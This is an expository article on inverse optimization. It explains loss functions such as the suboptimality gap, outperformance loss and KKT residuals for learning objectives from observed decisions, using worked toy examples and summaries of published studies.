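# Inverse optimization: loss functions for learning objectives from observed decisions

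## The inverse problem and what an observer can see

Inverse optimization is the branch of operations research that infers the objective behind a decision. It takes the decision, and usually the constraints, as known and looks for the costs, weights or preferences under which that decision would have been the best one available. Ordinary optimization instead computes the best decision from a given objective and constraints. *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) mentions a transport planner learning passengers' route preferences from traffic flows and a healthcare manager designing new treatments in view of old treatment plans. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) adds energy, cooperative games and finance.

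Inverse optimization is useful because it infers objectives, which are hard to observe, from observable decisions. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013) point out in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization* that we can record a player's moves in a game even though we cannot observe her utility function directly. Asking her to describe it would not help much either, since most people could not write down their own utility function.

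### The forward problem and its inverse

The forward problem is the optimization problem that the observer assumes the person or system to be solving:

minimize f(x, u, θ) over all x in X(u).

Here x is the decision. The signal u represents the known circumstances, which may vary from one decision to the next, and the feasible set X(u) contains the decisions available under u. The objective parameters θ are the unknown numbers, such as cost weights, that determine the objective. S(u, θ) is the set of optimal decisions, which may contain more than one.

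The function f depends on both u and θ, but the observer knows u and watches it change, while θ is unknown and constant. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) explains this distinction and gives the example of a thermostat. The decision x is a set-point between 70 and 76 °F, the signal u is the outside temperature, and the cost is θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)². The first term penalizes distance from an energy-saving 76 °F, and the second penalizes distance from a comfortable temperature, which differs from the outside temperature by a constant θ₂. Someone with a log of outside temperatures and set-points can try to estimate θ₁, the occupant's trade-off between energy and comfort.

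Given pairs (u₁, y₁), …, (u_N, y_N) of signals and observed decisions, the inverse problem is to find a θ that makes the observed decisions optimal, or as nearly optimal as possible. Parts of the constraints can also be unknown, but when the data are imperfect, most work estimates only the objective.

In ROUTES, the first of two small examples, a traveller chooses among three roads to minimize w × time + (1 − w) × toll. The unknown parameter is the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a true value of 0.2. The traveller takes road B.

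| Route | Time | Toll | Cost at weight w | Cost at w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 6 + 4w | 6.8 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 2 + 18w | 5.6 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 1 + 29w | 6.8 |

In DIAL, which Aswani and colleagues devised as a counterexample for one of their proofs, a person sets a dial x from 0 to 10 to minimize x² − (θ + u)x. The signal u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The true θ is 10, and the observer considers every θ from 0 to 10. If the dial had no stops, the best setting would be (θ + u)/2, where the slope 2x − (θ + u) is zero. Because the dial stops at 10, the best setting is (θ + u)/2 or 10, whichever is smaller. The person therefore sets the dial to 5 when u = 0 and to 10 when u = 20, although 15 would be best in the second case without the stop.

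When the signal is 20, every candidate θ predicts the same setting, 10, because (θ + 20)/2 is at least 10 for all of them. So only the decisions at u = 0 carry any information about θ.

### Conditions that an optimal decision satisfies

A decision is optimal if no feasible alternative has a lower objective value. Checking this directly means comparing the decision with every alternative, which is easy when choosing among three roads but impossible when the alternatives form a continuum. Optimality conditions replace these comparisons with a short list of equations and inequalities, which include an extra unknown for each constraint, called a multiplier or dual variable.

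For a linear problem, minimize c·x subject to aᵢ·x ≥ bᵢ for each constraint i, the multipliers come from a companion problem, the dual:

maximize Σ bᵢπᵢ subject to Σ πᵢaᵢ = c and πᵢ ≥ 0.

For any feasible x and π, c·x = Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·x) ≥ Σ πᵢbᵢ, so every feasible π gives a lower bound on the objective value. By strong duality, if the problem has an optimal solution, the largest of these bounds equals the minimum objective value. A feasible x is therefore optimal exactly when some feasible π gives c·x = Σ bᵢπᵢ. An equivalent test is complementary slackness, πᵢ(aᵢ·x − bᵢ) = 0 for every i, which means that any constraint x satisfies with strict inequality has a multiplier of zero.

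ROUTES fits this form if the traveller chooses nonnegative fractions of a trip, p_A, p_B and p_C, that add up to at least 1. Let π be the multiplier of the adding-up constraint and λ_r the multiplier of p_r ≥ 0. The dual then maximizes π subject to π + λ_r = cost of route r. Since λ_r cannot be negative, π is no greater than the cost of any route, and λ_r is the amount by which the cost of route r exceeds π. A traveller who takes B has p_B = 1, which forces λ_B = 0 and π = cost of B. At w = 0.2, this gives π = 5.6 and λ_A = λ_C = 1.2. An observer who does not know w can use the same conditions to bound it. B must cost no more than A, so 2 + 18w ≤ 6 + 4w, and no more than C, so 2 + 18w ≤ 1 + 29w. Hence 1/11 ≤ w ≤ 2/7 (roughly 0.09 to 0.29), and every weight in this interval, including the true one, is consistent with the choice of B.

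Curved objectives need the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a convex problem, minimize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, they require multipliers λᵢ such that:

- x is feasible: gᵢ(x) ≤ 0;
- no multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0;
- the slopes balance (stationarity): ∇f(x) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0;
- complementary slackness holds: λᵢgᵢ(x) = 0.

If some point satisfies every constraint of a convex problem with room to spare, x is optimal exactly when such multipliers exist. Stationarity means that a constraint blocks any direction in which the cost would still fall. For DIAL, with λ₁ for the stop at 0 and λ₂ for the stop at 10, the condition is 2x − (θ + u) − λ₁ + λ₂ = 0. At u = 0 and x = 5, both multipliers are zero. At u = 20 and x = 10, the condition becomes 20 − 30 + λ₂ = 0, so λ₂ = 10, which is the rate at which the cost would start to fall if the person could turn the dial past the stop.

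The same fact has two other forms. Bertsimas and colleagues use a variational inequality, ∇f(x)·(z − x) ≥ 0 for every feasible z, so no feasible move away from x initially lowers the cost. Aswani and colleagues use the convex version of strong duality. Here h(λ) is the minimum over all x of f(x) + Σ λᵢgᵢ(x). For λ ≥ 0 this is again a lower bound on the cost, and a feasible x is optimal if some such λ makes f(x) = h(λ). In DIAL at u = 20, the multipliers λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 10 give h = −200, which equals f(10) = 100 − 300.

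When the observed decision is optimal, the choice among these tests matters little. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in their survey *Inverse Optimization*, point out that the choice matters when the fit is imperfect, because a decision that fails one test by a little may fail another by a lot. Most losses in the literature come from measuring how far a decision is from passing one of these tests.

### One decision, explained exactly

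Geophysicists studied inverse problems first. Operations researchers became interested through papers by Burton and Toint in the early 1990s on seismic tomography: cut a geologic zone into cells, assume that earthquake waves take the quickest path through them, and reconstruct the travel times between cells from the arrival times at observation stations. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, gave the subject its standard early form. They start from a single decision x⁰ and a prior guess c at the cost vector. Their problem is to find the cost vector d closest to c that makes x⁰ optimal:

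minimize ‖d − c‖ subject to d = Σ πᵢaᵢ over the constraints that x⁰ meets with equality, πᵢ ≥ 0.

The constraint combines dual feasibility with complementary slackness, since the sum omits the slack constraints. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes, or the largest of them, the inverse of a linear program is also a linear program. Under mild regularity conditions, if the forward problem can be solved in polynomial time for linear costs, so can its inverse under either distance.

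In an earlier working paper, *Inverse Optimization, Part I* (1998), Ahuja and Orlin suggested applying the idea to the weights in a weighted sum of criteria, which is the situation in ROUTES. Suppose the observer's prior guess is w = 0.5. The roads then cost 8, 11 and 15.5, and A is best. The smallest change that makes B optimal lowers w to 2/7, where A and B tie. An observer who started from w = 0 would get 1/11 instead. The observed choice of B shows only that w lies between 1/11 and 2/7, and the estimate within that interval depends on the prior guess.

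In this formulation, x⁰ can be a target rather than a decision that somebody actually made. Ahuja and Orlin give the example of a planner who looks for the lowest total toll that will make drivers' own route choices add up to the most efficient traffic flow. The aim in design problems of this kind is an exact fit. In estimation, however, the decisions are observed and may not fit any of the candidate objectives.

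### Many decisions, none of them quite right

*Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, 2011) considers many decisions made under different signals. It calls an objective consistent if it makes every observed decision optimal, and notes that in applications no such objective may exist. DIAL shows how easily this happens. Suppose the observer reads the dial with an error of +1 or −1, each equally likely. Four kinds of record then occur equally often.

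| Signal u | True setting | Recorded setting | θ that would make the record optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 20 | 10 | 9 | −2 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | none: outside the feasible set |

No value of θ fits more than one row exactly, and the true value, 10, fits none. An observer who required an exact fit would have to conclude that the person is not optimizing.

Aswani et al. and Mohajerin Esfahani et al. trace such misfits to the same three sources. The first is measurement error, as in the table, where the person chose well but the choice was recorded inaccurately. The second is imperfect choice, which the literature calls bounded rationality. In this case, the person really did set the dial to 4, through haste or limited attention, and at u = 0 got an objective value of −24 when the minimum was −25. The third is a wrong model, where the person optimizes something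 that is not on the observer's list of candidates. For example, a traveller might take B for the scenery.

A record of signals and decisions is often not enough to distinguish measurement error, imperfect choice and a wrong model. A recorded 4 could be a misreading or a mistaken choice, although a recorded 11 must be a misreading if the stop is really at 10. The distinction matters because it determines what the analysis can aim for. With measurement error, there is a true θ, and we can ask whether an estimate approaches it as records accumulate. With imperfect choice, there may also be a true θ, but reproducing the observed behaviour also reproduces its mistakes. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) instead looks for objectives whose solutions beat the observed actions on every indicator. With a wrong model, none of the candidates is the true θ, and the most we can hope for is good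 prediction. In one experiment, Aswani and colleagues generated decisions as the square root of the signal, capped at 1, plus noise, and then fitted a quadratic cost that could not have produced them. Bertsimas and colleagues accept this limit from the start. They treat the system as a black box and claim only that their fitted model has predictive power, not that it reflects reality.

All three sources lead to the same change in the formulation. The older version treats optimality as a constraint that every observed decision must satisfy. The newer version, which Chan and colleagues call data-driven, replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimizes its average:

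minimize over θ: (1/N) Σ ℓ(uᵢ, yᵢ; θ).

The loss ℓ measures how badly the candidate θ fits a single observed decision. Inverse optimization is therefore much like regression, except that the prediction is itself the solution of an optimization problem, which may have several solutions. When Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues surveyed this kind of work, they knew of only three earlier papers, and each used a different loss.

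### The loss that nobody can compute

The natural loss for learning the objective is the squared difference between the true cost of the observed decision and the cost that the candidate objective assigns to it. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues call this the identifiability loss, but they set it aside because computing it requires the true cost of each decision, and the observer sees only signals and decisions. It is useful in synthetic experiments, where the researcher chose the true objective and can compare an estimate with it.

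More data would not remove the obstacle, because any strictly increasing transformation of an objective leaves its optimal decisions unchanged. In ROUTES, for example, the traveller still takes B if we double every cost and add 3. Observation can reveal at most which decisions are optimal under each signal.

This loss would also be of doubtful value if it were available. In ROUTES the true cost of B is 5.6. The candidate w = 0.1 puts it at 3.8 and w = 0.3 puts it at 7.4, so both are off by 1.8 and have a loss of 3.24. Yet w = 0.1 correctly predicts that the traveller takes B, while w = 0.3 predicts A.

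A usable loss can therefore depend only on the candidate objective, the signal and the observed decision. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues require it to be zero when the observed decision is optimal under the candidate and positive otherwise. Keshavarz and colleagues noticed that a constant cost makes every feasible decision optimal, so its loss is zero even though it explains nothing. The usual remedy is to fix part of the objective in advance. DIAL sets the coefficient of x² to 1, and ROUTES makes the two weights add up to 1.

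Many losses meet the requirement. One measures how far the observed decision's objective value exceeds the minimum under the candidate θ. Another measures how much the decision violates the candidate's optimality conditions. A third measures the distance between the observed decision and the one the candidate predicts. On perfect data, all three are zero at the true θ. On the four records from DIAL, none is zero there, and they are not all minimized by the same θ.

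## The suboptimality gap

When a candidate objective fails to make an observed decision optimal, we can ask how much the person would have overpaid if the candidate were right. The suboptimality gap measures this:

ℓ(u, y; θ) = f(y, u, θ) − min over x in X(u) of f(x, u, θ).

The first term is the objective value of the observed decision y, and the second is the lowest objective value achievable under the same signal, both computed with the candidate θ. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, who proposed the gap for records of many decisions, point out that it has a direct physical meaning, which KKT residuals lack. The gap has the same units as the objective, for example euros.

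In ROUTES, the gap for a traveller who takes B is the largest amount by which B costs more than any road on the list, B itself included:

max(0, (2 + 18w) − (6 + 4w), (2 + 18w) − (1 + 29w)) = max(0, 14w − 4, 1 − 11w).

At w = 0.5, B has an objective value of 11 and A has 8, so the gap is 3. As w falls, the gap shrinks to zero at w = 2/7, stays at zero until w = 1/11, and then rises to 1 at w = 0. The interval where the gap is zero is the one the optimality conditions gave earlier. Outside it, the gap measures how bad the misfit is.

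In DIAL, the gap is (y − θ/2)² when u = 0 and (10 − y)(10 + θ − y) when u = 20. Under the true θ of 10, the recorded settings 4 and 6 each have a gap of 1, while the recorded 9 has a gap of 11. All three readings are off by one unit, but the 9 has a larger gap because the cost is still falling steeply at the stop. The recorded 11 has a gap of −9 because it lies outside the feasible set and has a lower cost than any feasible setting. Chan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gap, so that such a decision also counts as a misfit. The section on statistical consistency discusses how these errors bias the estimate.

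### Convexity and a simple update rule

Suppose that the objective is a weighted sum of known features, f(x, u, θ) = θ·φ(x, u), as in ROUTES, where the features are time and toll. The gap is then

max over x in X(u) of θ·(φ(y, u) − φ(x, u)).

For each fixed alternative x, this expression is linear in θ. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the gap is convex in θ, and so is its average over the records. Any local minimum of the average is therefore a global minimum.

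The argument for convexity requires only that the objective be linear in θ. The features may be complicated functions of the decision, and the feasible set may be a list of three roads or a grid of whole numbers. The objective may also include a term with no unknown coefficient, such as x² in DIAL, because it only adds a constant to each linear function of θ. If θ enters nonlinearly, for instance as an exponent, the gap may not be convex. The observer also has to fix the scale of the weights to rule out the all-zero objective.

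Convexity also leads to a simple way of improving a guess. Let x̂ be the decision that a forward solver returns for the current weights θ. Since x̂ is one of the alternatives in the maximum, the gap at any other weights θ′ is at least θ′·(φ(y, u) − φ(x̂, u)), and at θ itself the two are equal. The vector

g = φ(y, u) − φ(x̂, u)

is therefore a subgradient: the slope of a flat surface that touches the gap at θ and never rises above it. In words, it is the features of the observed decision minus the features of the predicted one. The projected subgradient method averages g over the records, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and then returns them to the allowed set if they have left it.

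In ROUTES at w = 0.5, the solver returns A. B takes 10 more units of time than A and saves 4 in tolls, so g = (10, −4). Raising w increases the weight on time and lowers the weight on tolls by the same amount, so the slope in w is 10 + 4 = 14, which matches the piece 14w − 4 above. With a step size of 0.01, w moves from 0.5 to 0.36 and then to 0.22, where the solver returns B, the subgradient is zero and the search stops. Because the traveller accepted a slower road to save on tolls, the method lowers the weight on time until that choice is optimal.

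### Fitting as one convex program

If the forward problem is linear, the observer can skip the small steps and give the whole fitting task to a standard solver. The obstacle is the minimum inside the gap. Because the gap subtracts it, the observer who minimizes over θ faces a second optimization pulling the other way. Duality removes the conflict. Since the lowest cost equals the largest dual value, Σ bᵢπᵢ, the gap is the smallest value of c·y − Σ bᵢπᵢ over all feasible multipliers. Both levels now minimize, so they merge into a single problem. With records j = 1, …, N:

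minimize (1/N) Σⱼ (c·yⱼ − Σᵢ bᵢⱼπᵢⱼ) over c and all the πᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ πᵢⱼaᵢⱼ = c and πᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every record j, with c in the allowed set.

This is a linear program if the constraints on the cost vectors are linear. Since c = Σ πᵢaᵢ, each term of the sum also equals Σ πᵢ(aᵢ·y − bᵢ), the total violation of complementary slackness. When an exact fit exists, every term is zero and the constraints reduce to those of Ahuja and Orlin.

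For a traveller who takes B, the program minimizes (2 + 18w) − π, and any w from 1/11 to 2/7 solves it.

The program grows with the data because each record adds its own multipliers. If all the decisions come from the same forward problem, with identical constraints, one set of multipliers is enough for all of them, a simplification that Chan and colleagues credit to Babier and co-authors.

With few records, the weights that minimize the average gap may depend too much on chance patterns in the data. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore use duality to minimize the worst average gap over all data distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one. For linear objectives, this is still one convex program. For quadratic objectives, even evaluating the worst case for one candidate and one record is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. They instead solve a convex approximation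 that never understates the worst case. In one simulation, people picked random decisions with objective values within 1 unit of the optimum, and the observer had 10 records of 50 variables each. A well-chosen distance clearly improved predictions of the same people's optimal decisions.

### Whole-number decisions

Some decisions, such as which batches to run or which stop to drive to next, are choices among discrete options. When such a choice is modeled as a linear program with whole-number variables, no short list of multipliers certifies that a decision is optimal. Chan and colleagues explain that the dual variable of such a program is a function, and that writing it down can take exponentially many variables and constraints. This makes the merged program above impractical.

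We can still compute the gap, because any integer-programming solver can find the minimum value of the candidate objective. To compute the subgradient, we need only the decision that the solver returns. An observer can therefore fit the weights by calling the forward solver repeatedly, without knowing how it works.

A second method that relies on the forward solver uses cutting planes. It keeps a finite list of alternatives for each record and alternates between two steps:

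1. Choose the weights that minimize the total gap, counting only the alternatives on the lists. This is a linear program.
2. Run the forward solver with those weights. If it finds a decision cheaper than the lists allow for, add that decision to the list and go back to step 1.

Suppose the list for ROUTES is empty and the observer starts at w = 0.5. The solver returns A, which adds the requirement that the gap be at least 14w − 4. Every w up to 2/7 now appears to fit, and the linear program might pick w = 0. The solver then returns C, which adds the requirement that the gap be at least 1 − 11w. Only weights from 1/11 to 2/7 now have a gap of zero, and for any of them the solver finds nothing better than B. The method stops after finitely many rounds because the solver can return only finitely many corner solutions. In early rounds, the observer can stop the solver before it reaches the optimum,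 since any feasible decision that beats the observed one gives a valid requirement. Only the last rounds need exact solutions, to confirm that no requirement is missing.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap as defined so far is absolute. Chan and colleagues also describe a relative version, which divides the cost of the observed decision by the lowest possible cost and subtracts 1. The two gaps can rank candidates differently. In ROUTES at w = 0.5, B costs 11 and the lowest possible cost is 8, so the absolute gap is 3 and the relative gap is 37.5%. At w = 0, B costs 2 and the lowest possible cost is 1, so the absolute gap is 1 and the relative gap is 100%. The better explanation is therefore w = 0 if we use the absolute gap, but w = 0.5 if we use the relative gap.

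The relative gap does not depend on the units of cost, and it keeps a few large decisions from dominating the average. A 5% overspend counts the same on a long trip as on a short one. But the relative gap makes sense only when the lowest cost is positive. In DIAL, the lowest cost at u = 0 is −25 under the true θ and zero under θ = 0, where the ratio is undefined. Adding a constant to every cost also changes the relative gap, even though it does not change any decision.

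Relative gaps are also harder to minimize, because an average of ratios is generally not convex. The observer can avoid this difficulty when all the decisions come from one linear problem with a positive lowest cost. Multiplying c by a positive number does not change which decisions are optimal, so the observer can scale c to make the lowest cost 1. The relative gap is then c·y − 1, and the fit is again a linear program, with the extra constraint Σ bᵢπᵢ = 1.

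### When the observed choice is a poor one

So far the traveller has chosen well. Suppose we add a fourth road, D, to ROUTES, with time 25 and toll 3. B is both faster and cheaper, so no weight makes D the best road, but out of habit the traveller still takes D one day in ten and B on the other nine.

D costs 3 + 22w, so its gap is max(1 + 4w, 2 − 7w, 18w − 3), which is never zero. The gap is 1.8 at the true weight of 0.2 and falls to its minimum of about 1.36 at w = 1/11. The nine records of B don't favour the true weight over 1/11, because their gap is zero from 1/11 to 2/7. The single record of D therefore puts the lowest average gap over the ten days at w = 1/11, less than half the true weight. B and C tie at that weight, so a solver may recommend a road that the traveller never took. *Outperformance Inverse Optimization* calls such estimates compromise weights, which make the mistakes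 look as small as possible.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues offer one remedy for an observer who knows that people settle for decisions that are good enough. Their bounded-rationality loss ignores any shortfall up to a tolerance δ:

max(f(y, u, θ) − min over x in X(u) of f(x, u, θ) − δ, 0).

With δ = 2, both B and D have zero loss for every w from 0 to 0.25. The estimate is no longer pulled towards 1/11, and this range includes the true weight, but it also includes w = 0, under which C is the best road. A generous tolerance makes the data less misleading, but it also leaves more weights that fit the data.

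In practice, the observer is unlikely to know δ. If imperfect choice is the only source of misfit, the observer can estimate δ together with θ by finding the smallest δ that no record's gap exceeds. This minimizes the largest gap instead of the average gap, and the problem is still convex when θ enters linearly. For the traveller with the habit, however, it gives δ ≈ 1.36 and w = 1/11, the same compromise weight as before. The estimate is below the true shortfall of 1.8 because the method picks the smallest δ that fits the data.

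### Solutions that beat the observed choice

Akira Kitaoka's *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, published in October 2026, turns its aim of beating the observed choice on every indicator into a loss. Converted to costs, with every component of x something the person wants less of, the loss is

(lowest θ·x among feasible x with x ≤ y in every component) − (lowest θ·x among all feasible x).

The loss is zero when some optimal decision is at least as good as y on every criterion. It never exceeds the ordinary suboptimality gap, because y is one of the decisions allowed in the first term.

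For the traveller on road D, only B and D are no worse than D in both time and toll. The first term is therefore the cost of B, and the loss is max(0, 14w − 4, 1 − 11w), as if the traveller had taken B. The loss is zero for w from 1/11 to 2/7, so it no longer favours one end of that range. A zero loss guarantees only that some optimal road is no worse than the chosen one in both time and toll. At the two end points B ties with another road, so a solver could still return the other road, which is worse than D in time or toll. If the traveller takes A by mistake, the new loss does not help, since no other road is better than A in both time and toll.

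This change makes the loss nonconvex. It is now a difference of two convex functions, so a search can get stuck in a local minimum. Kitaoka gives two kinds of method, both of which need only a forward solver that can also handle the extra constraints x ≤ y. The first is the subgradient step from above, with y replaced by the best decision that matches or beats it. The second picks such a decision for every record, fits the weights by the ordinary gap as if people had chosen those decisions, then updates the picks and repeats. If each fit is solved exactly, the second method stops after finitely many rounds, though not always at the best weights; if the loss is zero, it has found them.

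Kitaoka compares the two losses on five problems. The knapsack and machine-scheduling problems use synthetic data. A film-selection problem uses MovieLens ratings, and two reading-list problems use the citation networks Cora and ogbn-arxiv, where the observed decision is how thoroughly a paper's actual citations cover each word. Except in scheduling, each run has 20 observations and between 20 and 100 weights. Three optimization methods fit the weights under both losses with the same limit on solver calls. The score adds up the amounts by which the predicted decisions fall short of the observed ones in each component. The table gives the number of runs in which the outperformance loss scored better than, the same as, or worse than the ordinary gap.

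| Experiment | Projected subgradient | Online Newton Step | MetaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 241 / 9 / 0 | 75 / 27 / 148 | 230 / 4 / 16 |
| Machine scheduling | 24 / 51 / 0 | 30 / 42 / 3 | 28 / 47 / 0 |
| Film selection | 97 / 2 / 1 | 45 / 23 / 32 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Reading lists, Cora | 92 / 2 / 6 | 59 / 19 / 22 | 72 / 11 / 17 |
| Reading lists, ogbn-arxiv | 81 / 15 / 4 | 74 / 22 / 4 | 63 / 30 / 7 |

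The outperformance loss had more wins than losses in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was the knapsack problem with the Online Newton Step, which probably did not converge within the budget. The most striking results came from the knapsack problem with the projected subgradient method, where the new loss matched or beat every observed decision in 76% to 98% of runs, depending on the number of weights, and the ordinary gap did so in at most 16%. But this experiment suits the new loss, because Kitaoka made the observed decisions by taking optimal ones and lowering each component by 1 with probability 0.2, so weights that beat them were certain to exist. In scheduling, most runs were ties. The score also counts exactly what the outperformance loss is meant to reduce, on the same observations that the methods fitted.

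If the learned weights give a unique optimum that matches or beats every observed decision, the probability that they fail on a new observation shrinks roughly in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of weights and N is the number of observations. This theorem requires N to be at least d, which most of the runs with 20 observations do not satisfy.

Weights can outperform the observed choices without reflecting the person's preferences. For a family of discrete feasible sets called M♮-convex sets, Kitaoka proves that equal weights bring the loss to zero whatever the person chose. The loss is therefore a poor guide to preferences, though this isn't a problem for someone who only wants better decisions.

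### Two studies of expert decisions

Two papers from August 2026, by overlapping teams centred on the University of Minnesota, use cutting planes to learn objectives from whole-number decisions by minimizing the ordinary suboptimality gap. Both teams would have preferred to minimize the distance between observed and predicted decisions, but that would have required a full set of whole-number constraints for every record in the fitting problem.

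Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, studied a Dow plant that makes eight products in a fixed order. The planners decide how long to run each product. An interview with one planner produced seven possible objectives: the cost of holding inventory, four penalties for too little or too much stock at the start or end of a run, a penalty for irregular cycle lengths, and a penalty for idle time. The team had 70 historical plans, each covering 200 time periods. They split the plans randomly five times, each time using 50 for fitting and 20 for testing.

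The holding cost received a weight of zero, although it was the only one of the seven that the company could readily quantify. A model that used it alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. The fit included a penalty that favours zero weights, so the zero alone might not mean much, but an expert planner confirmed that planners never work out holding costs when they plan. The weights on shortages were far larger than those on excess stock, and the planner agreed with that too.

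The team put eleven hypotheses drawn from the weights to the planner, who confirmed nine. One of the other two was that planners care more about stock at the end of a run than at the start. When the team let the weights vary over the planning horizon, the order reversed, matching the planner's view. The second was that planners penalise idle time only moderately, whereas the planner said that they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. Dixit and colleagues suspect that a few short, unexplained pauses in the historical plans held the learned penalty down, because a very high penalty would have made those plans look far from optimal. If so, the penalty is an example of a compromise weight in real data. The overall result is encouraging, but it rests on the judgement of one planner, who was reacting to hypotheses that the team had already formed.

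Fitting took about 800 seconds with five weights and 3,000 with seven. It took nearly 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours, with separate weights for each product and each quarter of the horizon.

Experts also follow rules of thumb, which a list of costs may leave out. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (Holani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) writes each candidate rule as a logical statement and subtracts a reward from the cost when the decision obeys it. The objective is linear in the rewards, so the gap stays convex and the same cutting-plane method can learn them along with the other weights.

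The first test uses a synthetic shift schedule with five workers and ten periods. The planner respects one worker's dislike of late shifts only when demand is low. The fitted model recovered this general pattern. Its normalized gap averaged 0.11%, but its normalized error in the decisions averaged 5.54%. When many schedules have nearly the same objective value, a model can have a tiny gap and still predict the wrong schedule.

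In the second test, a simulated planner assigns 15 products to three facilities to maximize total return, but never makes more than five products at any facility. With 500 training plans and the candidate rules included, the relative prediction error fell below 0.005, and total return received a weight of 48.8, compared with 1 for each of two decoy objectives. Without the rules, all three weights were 1. The gap could not account for the limit on products, so the fit produced a nearly flat objective, under which the observed plans were not far from optimal. Predictions were poor whenever the limit was tight.

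The third test uses real delivery routes from the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. Besides keeping travel time low, drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting the next, so the candidate rules reward staying within a group. The challenge scores predicted routes by their dissimilarity to the real ones, so lower scores are better.

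| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Distances only | 0.0633 |
| Learned costs between zones, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Grouping rules, no learned costs | 0.0573 |
| Grouping rules and learned costs | 0.0533 |

Grouping rules at two levels improved the predictions about as much as learning a separate cost for every pair of zones, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The rules helped because the routes predicted without them crossed between groups 11% to 18% more often than the drivers did, however long the fitting ran; adding the rules changed this to 2% to 6% less often. The suboptimality gap can reflect only the considerations that the observer has put into the objective, and travel costs alone did not include the drivers' habit of limiting crossings between groups.

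## Residuals of the optimality conditions

The suboptimality gap compares the observed decision with the best decision under the candidate objective. Two older losses use only the slope of the candidate objective at the observed decision. One measures how much the decision violates the KKT conditions, and the other measures how much it violates the variational inequality.

### The KKT residual

Keshavarz and colleagues let the KKT equations fail and record by how much. For a decision y observed under signal u, with constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, the two residuals are

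- stationarity: ∇f(y, u, θ) + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ(y);
- complementary slackness: λᵢgᵢ(y), one for each constraint.

The observer does not see the multipliers, so the loss uses the nonnegative ones that make the residuals smallest:

ℓ(u, y; θ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖stationarity residual‖² + ‖slackness residual‖².

Any convex penalty that is zero only when both residuals are zero would work, but Keshavarz and colleagues use the sum of squares in all their examples. They leave constraint violations out of the penalty because θ does not affect them.

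In DIAL at u = 0, with the true θ of 10, the slope at the reading of 4 is 2 × 4 − 10 = −2, so turning the dial up would still lower the cost. A negative slope is consistent with optimality only at the stop at 10, which is 6 units away. If that stop's multiplier is λ₂, the stationarity residual is λ₂ − 2 and the slackness residual is −6λ₂. The sum of squares, (λ₂ − 2)² + 36λ₂², is smallest at λ₂ = 2/37, where it equals 36/37 × 4 ≈ 3.89. Because the stop is so far away, its multiplier barely reduces the loss below the squared slope of 4.

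Fitting is convex because y is data. If the objective is a weighted sum of known functions, its slope at y is linear in the weights, while gᵢ(y) and ∇gᵢ(y) are known numbers. Both residuals are then linear in the unknowns, θ and λ, and a convex penalty on linear expressions is convex. The reading of 4, for example, contributes

(8 − θ − λ₁ + λ₂)² + (4λ₁)² + (6λ₂)².

The observer sums these terms over all records and minimizes the total jointly over θ and every record's multipliers. Chan and colleagues point out that the problem is no longer convex when the constraints are also unknown, because λᵢgᵢ(y) is then a product of two unknowns.

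In one experiment, Keshavarz and colleagues simulated a consumer who buys five products to maximize utility minus the price paid. They generated 200 purchases at random prices between 8 and 12. The true utility was a sum of square roots, but the fitted model allowed only quadratic utilities, so it could not match it exactly. The model's demand predictions had a relative error of 5.4% on the purchases used for fitting and 6% on new ones.

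Another experiment judged the learned objective by the cost of the decisions it produced. The observed decisions came from a controller that keeps a noisy system near zero by solving, at each step, a planning problem that covers many future steps. A quadratic estimate of future costs, learned from 100 of these decisions, let a much simpler controller look only one step ahead. Over 1,000 steps with the same disturbances, the average cost was 173.0 for the original controller and 173.4 for the simpler one. Both experiments gave good results, but neither added measurement error to the decisions.

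### Adding slopes to costs

The KKT residual adds quantities in different units. If DIAL's cost is in euros and x is in degrees, the stationarity residual is in euros per degree. The slackness residual is in euros, because it is the product of a multiplier in euros per degree and a distance in degrees. The relative importance of the two therefore depends on the units in which the observer measures x.

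For a feasible setting in DIAL, the squared residual is s²d²/(1 + d²), where s is the slope and d is the distance to the stop in the direction of falling cost. The reading of 4 at u = 0 has s = −2 and d = 6, and the reading of 9 at u = 20 has s = −12 and d = 1. Measuring x in tenths of a unit divides every slope by 10 and multiplies every distance by 10.

| Loss at θ = 10 | u = 0, x = 4 | u = 20, x = 9 | Ratio |
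|---|---|---|---|
| Squared KKT residual, x in tens | 105.9 | 142.6 | 1.3 |
| Squared KKT residual, x in units | 3.89 | 72 | 18.5 |
| Squared KKT residual, x in tenths | 0.040 | 1.43 | 35.7 |
| Suboptimality gap, any unit | 1 | 11 | 11 |

The ratio determines how strongly each record influences the estimate of θ. On the four equally frequent records from DIAL, switching from units to tenths moves the best-fitting θ from about 6.6 to about 5.0, even though the person and the data are the same.

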